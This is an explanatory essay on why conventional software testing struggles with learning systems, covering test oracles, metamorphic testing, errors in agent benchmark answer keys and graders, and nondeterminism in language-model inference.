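# Unpredictable behaviour in learning systems and why conventional software testing misses it

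## What an ordinary software test assumes

Software testing checks whether a program does what it should, mostly by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Conventional testing methods developed around programs whose behaviour a programmer writes out as rules. Much of the software now in use consists of learning systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. Photo classifiers, product recommenders and chatbots are examples. Learning systems sometimes give outputs that their makers did not expect, and their behaviour can change after release. Researchers in software engineering and in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have argued that conventional testing is poorly suited to catching either problem.

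### A shipping fee and three tests

An online shop charges 5 for shipping on orders under 50, and nothing on orders of 50 or more. That sentence is a specification. It states what a program must do, and someone can check the program against it. The program has to decide only whether the total is less than 50.

A test case pairs an input with the result that the specification requires. Three cases are enough for the shipping fee. An order of 49.99 should cost 5 to ship, and orders of 50 and 50.01 should ship free. The tester runs the program on each order and then needs a way to decide whether the returned fee is right, which testers call a test oracle. Here the oracle is trivial, because the specification gives the right fee and a computer can compare it with the program's output. SWEBOK, a guide to the software engineering body of knowledge, treats an oracle as a requirement for any testing,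 and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem.

Why should three orders, out of the millions the shop might receive, justify any confidence? The answer lies in where programmers slip. They rarely get the middle of a range wrong, but they often put its edge in the wrong place or pick the wrong comparison sign. Testers therefore divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, here "under 50" and "50 and up", and aim their tests at the edges of the groups. The technique is called boundary value analysis. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, work through it for a login name of at least six characters, swapping every possible wrong sign into the rule and checking which test inputs expose the mistake. The same exercise for the shipping fee looks like this:

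| Rule for charging the fee | Order of 49.99 | Order of 50 | Order of 50.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| total < 50 (correct) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| total ≤ 50 | 5 | 5 (wrong) | 0 |
| total = 50 | 0 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 0 |
| total ≠ 50 | 5 | 0 | 5 (wrong) |
| total ≥ 50 | 0 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) |
| total > 50 | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 5 (wrong) |

Every wrong comparison sign fails at least one test. Only the order of 50.01 catches the rule "total ≠ 50". The tests also catch a wrong threshold. If the programmer writes "total < T", the order of 49.99 pays the fee only if T is above 49.99, and the order of 50 avoids it only if T is at most 50. Prices are in whole cents, so T must be 50 for both tests to pass.

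These three tests can still miss errors. If a programmer meant to write the rule as "total ≤ 49.99" but typed "=" instead of "≤", the program would pass all three and fail a fourth at 49.98. The tests would also miss an added line that charges 9 on orders of exactly 73.20, though anyone reading the program would see it. We can be confident in the program because it passes the tests and because we know it has a single threshold and treats everything on one side of it alike. In larger programs, this is harder to know. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) notes that testers have no clear and objective method for finding the groups of inputs that a program treats alike, or the boundaries between them.

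Code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. The orders of 49.99 and 50 take the program down different branches, so together they cover all of it. Orders of 10 and 1,000 would also cover all of it but would miss most misplaced thresholds, since coverage shows only that the tests reached the code. A regression test is a test rerun after a change to check that what worked before still works. If the shop adds a discount for members next year, somebody reruns the three orders, and if a fee has changed, the edit probably caused it.

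*Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's (ISTQB) entry-level exam, describes how software failures usually arise. A person makes an error, which leaves a defect (a bug) in the code, and running that code may cause a failure. A developer then reproduces the failure, finds the defect and removes it. According to the syllabus, testing can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none, and testing everything is impossible except in trivial cases. The syllabus also separates verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks it against what users need. For example, a shipping program could pass every test against its specification and still annoy customers who expected sales tax to count toward the free-shipping threshold.

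### How a learning system gets its behaviour

Suppose the same shop wants software that decides from a customer's photograph whether a returned mug is damaged. Nobody can write a rule for deciding this from the colours of a few million pixels. So the staff collect 10,000 such photographs and label each one "damaged" or "sound" by hand. They use 9,000 for training and set the other 1,000 aside.

The engineers then choose a model, which is a long formula that turns pixel values into a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely damage is. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and these start out at random values. The engineers also choose a training objective, a measure of how badly the model is doing. For one photograph x with label y and weights w, a loss ℓ(f(x, w), y) is small when the model's output f(x, w) is close to the label and large when it is far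 off. The objective is the average over the n training photographs:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

A training program works out, for each weight, which small change would lower L. It nudges all the weights that way and repeats the step many thousands of times. When L has stopped falling, the engineers freeze the weights and run the model on the 1,000 photographs they set aside. If it judges 960 correctly, it has scored 96% on the held-out test, which uses data kept back from training but drawn from the same source. Chatbots are trained in much the same way, but on text. They are first trained to predict the next fragment of text, and a later stage called post-training uses example answers and reward signals to shape how they respond to questions.

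The finished damage checker has no counterpart to "if the total is less than 50". Its code multiplies and adds in the same order for every photograph, and the output depends on weights that no person chose. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine behaviour* that the code for setting up and training a model can be quite simple while the result is very complex, and that even someone who has the source code may be unable to predict the output. They grant that research on interpreting models has made some progress. In general, though, the way to find out what the checker will do with a particular photograph is to run it.

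As a result, code coverage loses most of its meaning. Processing one photograph of a mug runs nearly every line of code, so a single test scores close to 100% but gives the tester almost no information. Testers have looked for substitutes, and ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2022) has an entry for "neuron coverage", a measure of how many of a neural network's internal units a set of tests activates.

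Learning systems also need a different kind of specification. An ordinary program's behaviour depends on its code. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) formally describes a learning system's behaviour as a function of the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions of the features computed from that data, the weights, any prompt that accompanies the input, and the environment in which everything runs. A requirement then consists of an evaluation dataset, a list of measures and a threshold for each, such as "at least 95% correct on these 1,000 photographs". That requirement is precise and a computer can check it, but a model can meet it whichever 50 photographs it gets wrong.

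### Surprises, bugs and attacks

A customer photographs a cracked white mug on a white tablecloth, and the damage checker reports it as undamaged. This is an output deviation, meaning an output that differs from what designers or users expected, whether or not anyone wrote a test for it. The definition refers to expectations because a learning system often has no fuller standard, and expectations vary. *Participatory AI* (2025) observes that what counts as a good output depends on context and on values that differ between groups of users and change over time. A deviation need not be harmful. In *Enabling human-centered AI*, Xu and Dainoff (2021) say that one strength of AI systems is that they may handle situations their designers never anticipated.

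Evolving behaviour is any change in how a system responds that occurs after testing, whether through learning, updates, memory or changes around the model. If the shop retrains its checker every month on the latest returns, the April version may misjudge a photograph that the March version judged correctly, even if no engineer made a mistake. Rahwan and colleagues give examples from systems in use: developers push upgrades to machines that customers already own, and recommenders keep adjusting to new customer choices. They also describe trading programs that can learn peculiar short-term strategies from their past trades and the market's response to them.

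Neither of these is a coding bug, though bugs can cause both. If the routine that loads photographs swapped red and blue, the checker would misjudge many mugs, but an ordinary test would quickly find the error by loading a plain red square and checking what colour comes out. A developer could then correct the faulty line. With the white mug, every line does what its programmer meant, and the problem may be that the training set has too few white mugs on white cloth. *Participatory AI* describes bugs in traditional software as typically reproducible and traceable. A developer who cannot trace a failure to a line of code has to work on the data, the objective or the training instead.

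Deliberate attacks are a separate matter. Rahwan and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as synthetic inputs that fool a system into producing an undesired output. A fraudster who prints a speckled sticker because he has worked out that the checker will take it for a crack is attacking the system, while the customer with the white tablecloth is only returning a mug. Both may trigger the same weakness in the weights, but a defender has to plan for a fraudster who searches for the worst input, whereas ordinary customers produce bad inputs at a rate that depends on their habits. Attackers can also exploit evolving behaviour by feeding a system false examples so that it learns the wrong thing.

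### The human-centred AI account

Traditional testing methods assume predictable output because they were developed around non-AI systems, so Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) conclude that they need improving. Their paper, *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, is an influential statement of this complaint in human-centred AI, an approach within human-computer interaction that aims to base AI development on people's needs and keep people in control. They searched four databases for papers from the preceding ten years, found about 890, and sorted the problems raised into seven groups, listing machine behaviour first. Washing machines, lifts and conventional office software typically behave as expected, they write, because their designers built them on fixed rules. An AI system's behaviour could be non-deterministic and unexpected, and it may keep changing as the system learns.

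The paper's remedies come from ordinary user-centred software design. It recommends that designers build a version, evaluate it with end users and revise it, repeating the cycle until they have minimised the undesirable results. After release, they should retrain the system on users' feedback. Users should also take part in training, for instance through interactive machine learning, in which they select, label or create the training examples. The paper offers less on testing itself. It calls for methods informed by behavioural science and for long-term studies of a system, but leaves how to measure evolving performance as an open question for the field.

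Much of the diagnosis comes from Rahwan and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers who proposed studying machines as biologists study animals, through experiment and observation, regardless of what the builders intended. They borrowed four questions from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops, what function it serves and how it evolved. Xu and colleagues adopted the account of development, in which design choices, training data and experience shape behaviour, along with its examples of a self-driving car that changes with its upgrades and a recommender that adapts to its customers. They added a programme for designers and the criticism of software testing.

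Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, each include a table that repeats the claim nearly unchanged. Both propose iterative design, user testing and user participation to address unexpected machine behaviour. Gao and colleagues expect iterative design and user testing to reduce biased output, while Xu writes of avoiding it. Gao and colleagues write that existing software testing methods fail to consider machine behaviour. Xu says the same of software engineering methods, without singling out testing.

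The 2021 paper is a qualitative literature review that acknowledges it may be incomplete, and it tests none of its remedies. It is good evidence that many researchers had the same concerns, but it provides no evidence that a round of user testing makes a learning system more predictable. Xu and Dainoff also concede in their companion article that design methods of this sort themselves rely on anticipating how the system will behave, which weakens the case for using them to address unanticipated behaviour.

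The account also fails to distinguish between "unexpected", "non-deterministic", "biased" and "evolving". A damage checker with frozen weights could give the same answer to the same photograph every time, never change after release, and still give answers its developers did not expect. Alenezi separates the issues somewhat better, identifying three premises of conventional development: identical inputs and state produce identical outputs, the code is the single source of truth, and checking code against a specification assures quality. An even finer division is useful for judging what tests miss.

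### Five assumptions

The argument that conventional testing misses output deviations and evolving behaviour starts from five assumptions that an ordinary test makes. All five hold for the shipping fee. If a learning system breaks one of them, according to the argument, passing a test no longer justifies as much confidence as it does for the shipping fee.

1. A correct output can be stated. The tester knows that an order of 50.01 ships free before running anything, and so does everyone else who has read the specification.

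2. The same input gives the same output. If the order of 50.01 ships free today, it will ship free on the thousandth run, so one run is enough and a developer can reproduce any failure at will.

3. Tested cases speak for untested ones. Nobody tries an order of 80 or of 3,000, because the order of 50.01 stands in for both.

4. The system tested is the system used. The program at the checkout is the one that passed, and it stays that way until somebody edits it, at which point somebody also reruns the tests.

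5. Parts that work separately work together. One programmer tests the shipping fee, another the sales tax and a third the members' discount, and the checkout adds up the results. Testers do check the joined program too, but they can get by with fairly few such checks, since each part has a defined job and a change to one leaves the others doing theirs as before.

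## Deciding whether an output is wrong

Unlike the tester of the shipping fee, many testers do not know the correct output in advance, as Weyuker (1982) argued in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the correct output would take an extraordinary amount of time. Some programs are non-testable because they were written to find an unknown answer, such as where a comet will be in 2090. Others produce too much output for anyone to check. Testers can also misunderstand what a program is supposed to do and unknowingly approve wrong outputs.

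*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys ways of automating the decision. A tester can derive expected outputs from a formal specification or a model of the program. A programmer can also write conditions into the code, such as "the fee is never negative", that trigger an alert when they are violated. If none of these is adequate, Barr and colleagues write, the final source of information about whether an output is correct is a human, who may know of expectations and norms that are not in any formal specification.

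Some substitutes take less effort, but they have gaps. Treating every crash as a failure requires no specification, as Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) note in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, but it misses a program that prints the wrong number without crashing. Some tools record a program's current output and use it as the expected output from then on. They detect later changes, but they accept the effects of any fault already in the program as correct. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as useful but fallible aids that can mislead a tester into believing that a program passed when it did something wrong (a miss) or failed when it behaved properly (a false alarm).

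### When nobody can write the rule

The shop's damage checker has an oracle of a kind, since staff can look at a photograph and say whether the mug is damaged. But the shop trained a model because nobody could write a rule for damage, so the tester has no rule to settle whether, for example, a hairline crack in the glaze counts. Suppose it does, but the staff overlooked such cracks when they labelled the photographs. The held-out test then contains the same mistake as the training set, and a model that has learned to ignore hairline cracks is scored as correct on them. A requirement of the kind Alenezi describes, with a dataset, measures and thresholds, cannot expose the mistake, because it defines correctness as agreement with the labels and the shop has no other document to check the labels against.

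When the output is text, a question can have many good answers. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot why a parcel is late, a test that requires an exact match with one reference answer would reject nearly all the acceptable replies. A looser test that only looks for the word "refund" would wrongly accept "we never give refunds". Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find this problem especially acute for agents, which are models that act over several steps by using tools. They call correctness for agents "distributional rather than point-valued", because the same query can produce different but equally acceptable responses. Acceptability may also depend on who is asking, so a product manager and a technical lead might need different answers to the same question.

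Some outputs of learning systems are easy to check. If a model gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633, anyone can multiply them. The first assumption fails where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, or where people disagree about what a good answer is.

### Comparing outputs with each other

Metamorphic testing, one of the techniques in the survey by Barr and colleagues, compares a program's outputs with each other when the correct output is unknown. The tester states a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs, then looks for pairs that break it. For example, it could be used on a program that finds pedestrians in pictures from a car's camera and draws a box around each one.

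1. The tester runs the detector on a street picture. It returns one box, 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. Nobody checks whether there is really a person inside.

2. The tester makes a second picture by multiplying the brightness of every pixel by 0.9.

3. The tester states the relation: every box in the first output must have a counterpart in the second. Two boxes are counterparts if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover.

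4. The tester runs the detector on the darker picture and compares. If the new box sits 4 pixels to the right of the old one, the two share 36 × 100 = 3,600 pixels and cover 4,400 in total. The ratio is 0.82, so the relation holds. If the detector returns no box, the relation fails.

A failure means that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Either the detector missed a real person in the darker picture, or it mistook something else, such as a lamp post, for a person in the original. The tester does not yet know which, but has found a fault without labelling any pictures and can repeat the test on a million more.

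The test can also miss faults. If a pedestrian really is in the picture, there are four possible results:

| Original picture | Darker picture | Relation | Does the test reveal a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| found | found | holds | there is none |
| found | missed | fails | yes |
| missed | missed | holds | no |
| missed | found | holds | no |

A relation that required boxes to match in both directions would catch the case in the last row. It still could not catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses both times, because the two wrong outputs agree. A detector that never draws a box would pass all these tests. Other relations can help, such as one that requires an extra box when the tester pastes a pedestrian into an empty stretch of pavement. But the tester has to judge where each relation stops applying, since darkening a picture by 10% should not hide anyone, while darkening it by 99%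 should.

In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for testing language-processing models that made similar comparisons part of a routine. It has three kinds of test, illustrated here with a sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with an obvious answer, so the program must classify "The soup was not good" as negative. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as moving the restaurant from Leeds to York, and checks that the classification stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect has a known direction, so adding "and the waiter was rude" must not make the classification more positive. The invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations. Minimum functionality tests do need expected answers, but only in cases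 where anyone could supply them.

Evaluators now apply invariance tests to agents that carry out whole tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had a model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, and separately changed details such as date formats in the agent's tools. They scored robustness to paraphrasing as

R = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1)

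Unlike the pedestrian test, R needs an answer key, because measuring accuracy requires one, but it has a similar blind spot. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks under either wording gets a perfect 1, even if the wording changes which tasks it solves. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately let an agent with low accuracy get a perfect score, because they wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, but this means that nobody should read R on its own.

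### Errors in the answer key

People make mistakes when they write answer keys. Tau-bench, a widely used benchmark from the company Sierra, tests agents on customer service tasks. A second model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database while following a written policy. The grading code compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce, and checks that the agent's replies contain required text.

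*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the benchmark by hand and corrected 24 of its 50 airline tasks. One reference solution sent a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed this only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking. Another task accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free bags, which was equally valid. The revision changed the models' ranking. On the original airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, Qwen3-Thinking 49.3% and GPT-5 45.3%. On the revised tasks, GPT-5 scored 78.9%, Claude 72.1% and Qwen 58.5%. The revision also clarified vague instructions, so errors in the reference solutions may not account for the whole change.

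Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the same 50 tasks before learning of this work. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, they judged 25 tasks faulty, 20 of which were also on the first team's list. The two audits therefore disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, although both teams could consult the written policy. Wrong answer keys also distort measures other than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident if the key marks that answer wrong. They used only the 26 tasks that the first audit had not judged faulty.

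Other benchmarks besides tau-bench contain errors. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 of them (34%). BIRD's own team had changed 21 of the 68 in a November 2025 update and left the other 47 unchanged. Checking tasks before release helps. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that its team reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correcting before they could be included.

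Wrong keys of this sort often produce false alarms, and somebody may notice these when a good agent keeps failing. People are less likely to notice misses, because few investigate a pass. *Veritas* (2026) examined tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, and found 24 airline tasks in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. On those tasks, the grading code cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing.

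The grading code can also contain bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) traces one through 4,320 recorded runs on tau-bench's retail tasks. Tau-bench's grading function takes a hash of the database as the agent left it, then resets the database and replays the reference solution to work out the expected result. The verdict is correct, but the function never restores the agent's version of the database. Tau-bench's own software uses this first verdict, so the bug doesn't affect it. Chen's software scored each run separately after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed the database check.

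Chen corrected the results by replaying every recorded action on a clean database. All 33,402 responses from the agents' tools matched the originals character for character, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The error had helped some agents more than others. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 98.0% to about 64% and from first place to third. Qwen3.7-Plus took first place with 73.1%, though its lead over Qwen3.8-Max was too small to be conclusive.

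Chen proposes eight checks for catching faults like this without a second, trusted grader. Several resemble the methods for testing programs that lack an oracle. Scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict, which is an invariance test. A run that accomplishes nothing must fail and the reference solution must pass, which are minimum functionality tests. To test the checks, Chen planted seven kinds of fault in three versions of the grading setup. The checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and setup that behaved measurably differently from the original. All three misses came from a grader that hid its own internal errors. Chen designed all the faults, so the result does not show how many unknown faults the checks would find. An attempt to apply the checks to a second benchmark failed because Chen could not reconstruct the correct final state from its records.

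### Models as graders

An answer key is of little use for an open-ended reply, so evaluators often have another model grade it. The grading model receives the task, the output and usually a rubric, a written procedure for reaching a verdict. It can read far more replies than people can. But it is also a learning system, so someone has to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

In their audit, Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the records of failed runs, asked whether the agent or the task was at fault, and compared the answers with human reviewers' judgments. The reviewers found 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. GPT-5 flagged 23 of these and Claude flagged 24, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks and Claude nine. The reviewers had used the models' verdicts as a starting point, so fully independent reviewers might have agreed with the models less. Both models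 date from 2025, and newer ones may grade better.

Narrower questions give better results. Chen had a model judge whether an agent had stopped making progress, and compared its verdicts with a mechanical rule that looked for five or more near-empty replies in a row. The two agreed on 98.1% of 210 runs, but Chen had deliberately selected stalled runs for about half of that sample. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 runs stall in ordinary use, and that the model is right 98.1% of the time about both stalled and healthy runs. It will flag about 98 stalled runs and 188 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so roughly two in three flags will be false alarms.

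A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most failures. Zhao and colleagues tested SEER, a model that reads a piece of code and a test and predicts whether the test will pass. On projects outside its training data, SEER was right 86.72% of the time but caught only 2.95% of the failures. Only 9.1% of the cases were failures, so a program that always predicted "pass" would have been right 90.9% of the time. Their own model, trained to give more weight to failures, caught 23% of them, but only about one in six of its failure predictions was correct. They do not consider it dependable enough for real use.

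Kirgis and colleagues still argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can be a competent grader, because looking for one behaviour in a fixed record is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The results on stalled runs fit that argument, but the audit results show that the advantage shrinks quickly when the grader must interpret a policy. A team that uses a model grader should therefore test it on cases as varied as those it will grade in use, and report its misses and false alarms separately.

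### Software that never had an oracle

Conventional programs can also lack an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and they can still be tested. Weyuker was writing about such programs, and scientists have long tested numerical software without knowing the right outputs. Patel and Hierons (2017) reviewed techniques for testing systems without an oracle, including metamorphic testing and comparison with independently written versions. A missing oracle is therefore not enough to explain why conventional testing fails on learning systems.

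But a numerical programmer who doesn't know the right answer usually knows an equation it must satisfy. A programmer can test a sine program without knowing the sine of 0.7391, because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. If the program's results for the two sides differ by more than rounding error, it has a fault. Similarly, a comet simulation that contains only the comet and the sun should match the exact path, which a formula gives for two bodies. No equation supports the rule about darker pictures, which holds only for changes below a limit that a person chose.

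Comparing independently built versions also helps less with learning systems. If two teams write a comet simulation from the same equations and get different results, they can go back to the equations to find out who is wrong. If two teams train damage checkers on the same labelled photographs, a disagreement will point them to a photograph worth examining. But if the staff who labelled the photographs overlooked hairline cracks, both models will probably miss them too, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

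Some scientific software is in a similar position. Climate models contain approximations for clouds that scientists tune to match observations, and no equation gives the correct settings. Still, for most learning systems the standard of correctness is a collection of human judgements, which contain errors. The damage checker agreed with 960 of 1,000 labels. If 40 of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 100%. It would be 92% if the model repeated all 40 mistakes, and 100% if the wrong labels were on the 40 photographs where it disagreed with the staff.

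## Different outputs from the same input

Even when a tester knows the correct output for an input, one run is enough to test that input only if the program gives the same output every time. The shipping fee program does, but a chatbot may tell one customer that a late parcel qualifies for a refund and tell another, who typed the same question, that it does not.

The same input can produce different outputs for two reasons. Developers usually build randomness into the way a chatbot picks its words. Even if they switch it off, rounding errors can differ from run to run and change the output. Researchers often discuss sensitivity to rewording alongside these causes, but a reworded question is a different input, so a different answer to it is not nondeterminism, and testers have to look for it in another way.

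### Sampling and temperature

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score z for every token it knows, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature, T, controls how much the draws vary. Suppose that at T = 1 the next token is "refund" with probability 60%, "replacement" with 30% and "voucher" with 10%. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" means the software always picks that token.

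Randomness can be useful. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool would be poor if it produced the same ideas every time, and that an agent may need a temperature above 0 to reach its best accuracy.

A developer can replay a run's random draws by recording the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling and does not remove numerical differences.

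### Rounding errors and server load

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature 0, where the software does no random sampling and should give the same answer each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the cause in four steps.

1. Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition matters. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

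2. A model's output depends on a huge number of long sums. The graphics processor (GPU) that computes them has many cores, and its software decides how to divide the work among them.

3. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can add up whole sums on its own. If it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into parts and combine them at the end. The numbers then get added in a different order.

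4. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had attributed such differences to the order in which parallel computations run. Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes this explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result each time, and the computation that produces an LLM's answers typically contains no step that depends on which core finishes first. The two explanations do not differ on rounding, and Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size in their experiments, so their results are compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's explanation.

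Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but a test that required an exact match with a stored answer would have failed most of the time.

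The company then replaced the relevant GPU programs with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the fix slowed responses. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

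Rounding can also change whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

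Models that reason at length before answering varied most, and their two most likely next tokens often had almost equal probabilities. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, while on another "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two runs choose different words, everything after them can differ. Computing with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed the variation on AIME'24 and cut it to 0.12 points on MATH500. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding shifts the probabilities themselves, so it may also affect performance above temperature 0.

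### A test that passes nine times in ten

Suppose the shop has a refund agent that handles a certain request correctly on 90% of independent runs. A tester who tries the request once will probably see it pass and move on. But the chance of five passes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, even though the chance of at least one pass in five is 99.999%.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between success in one attempt, success with retries and success on every attempt. The corresponding benchmark measures are pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A high pass@k may be enough for a programmer who checks each attempt and can ask for another, but a shop that lets an agent pay refunds unattended needs a high pass^k.

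Random variation also makes regression tests less reliable. Suppose the shop runs 100 tests, each of which passes 90% of the time, then makes a change that has no effect on the agent and runs them all again. Each test has a 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% chance of giving a different result the second time. On average, nine tests will go from pass to fail and nine from fail to pass. A developer who searches the latest change for the cause of the new failures won't find it.

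The same model can score very differently on separate runs of the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, ran several models three times each on an expense reimbursement task. Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while Doubao scored 0.10 every time. A tester who ran each model once might have ranked Qwen far ahead of Doubao or level with it.

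Averaging over many tasks reduces random variation in scores, but not always enough. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools). The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points. Developers often present gains of two or three points as progress, and some of those gains may be noise.

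### How consistent are agents?

Rabanser and colleagues included repeated runs in a wider study of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and the researchers used the 165 questions in its validation set. They also used the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that had no known errors in the answer key. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

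Their measure of outcome consistency uses p, the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed. The task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The refund agent with p = 0.9 on every task would score 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest would have the same accuracy but a consistency of 1. It would be easier to manage, because the shop could find the tasks it fails and give them to staff.

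Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. If an agent's five runs on each task either all agreed or split four to one, a score of 0.87 would mean that they all agreed on about 80% of tasks, and 0.55 would mean about 30%. Rabanser and colleagues call these scores low, which is fair for an agent that works unsupervised.

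An earlier version of the study reported scores of 0.30 to 0.75, partly because of a mistake in the formula. Four successes in five runs should score 0.36, but the old formula gave −0.25, which the software replaced with 0. Any disagreement between runs therefore counted as complete inconsistency. The final study also added newer models and blocked several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers, so the formula may not explain the whole difference.

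The corrected scores describe the five runs that took place, as Princeton intended, but they are too optimistic as forecasts. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 in the long run, but five runs cannot split evenly, and its average score would be 0.2. An agent with a 90% chance would average 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy. At a given accuracy, the score is lowest when the agent has the same success rate on every task. An agent that is right half the time can score 0, while one that is nearly always wrong cannot score much below 1. The table sets the scores from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, beside these minimums:

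| Agent on tau-bench | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.348 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.042 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.348 |

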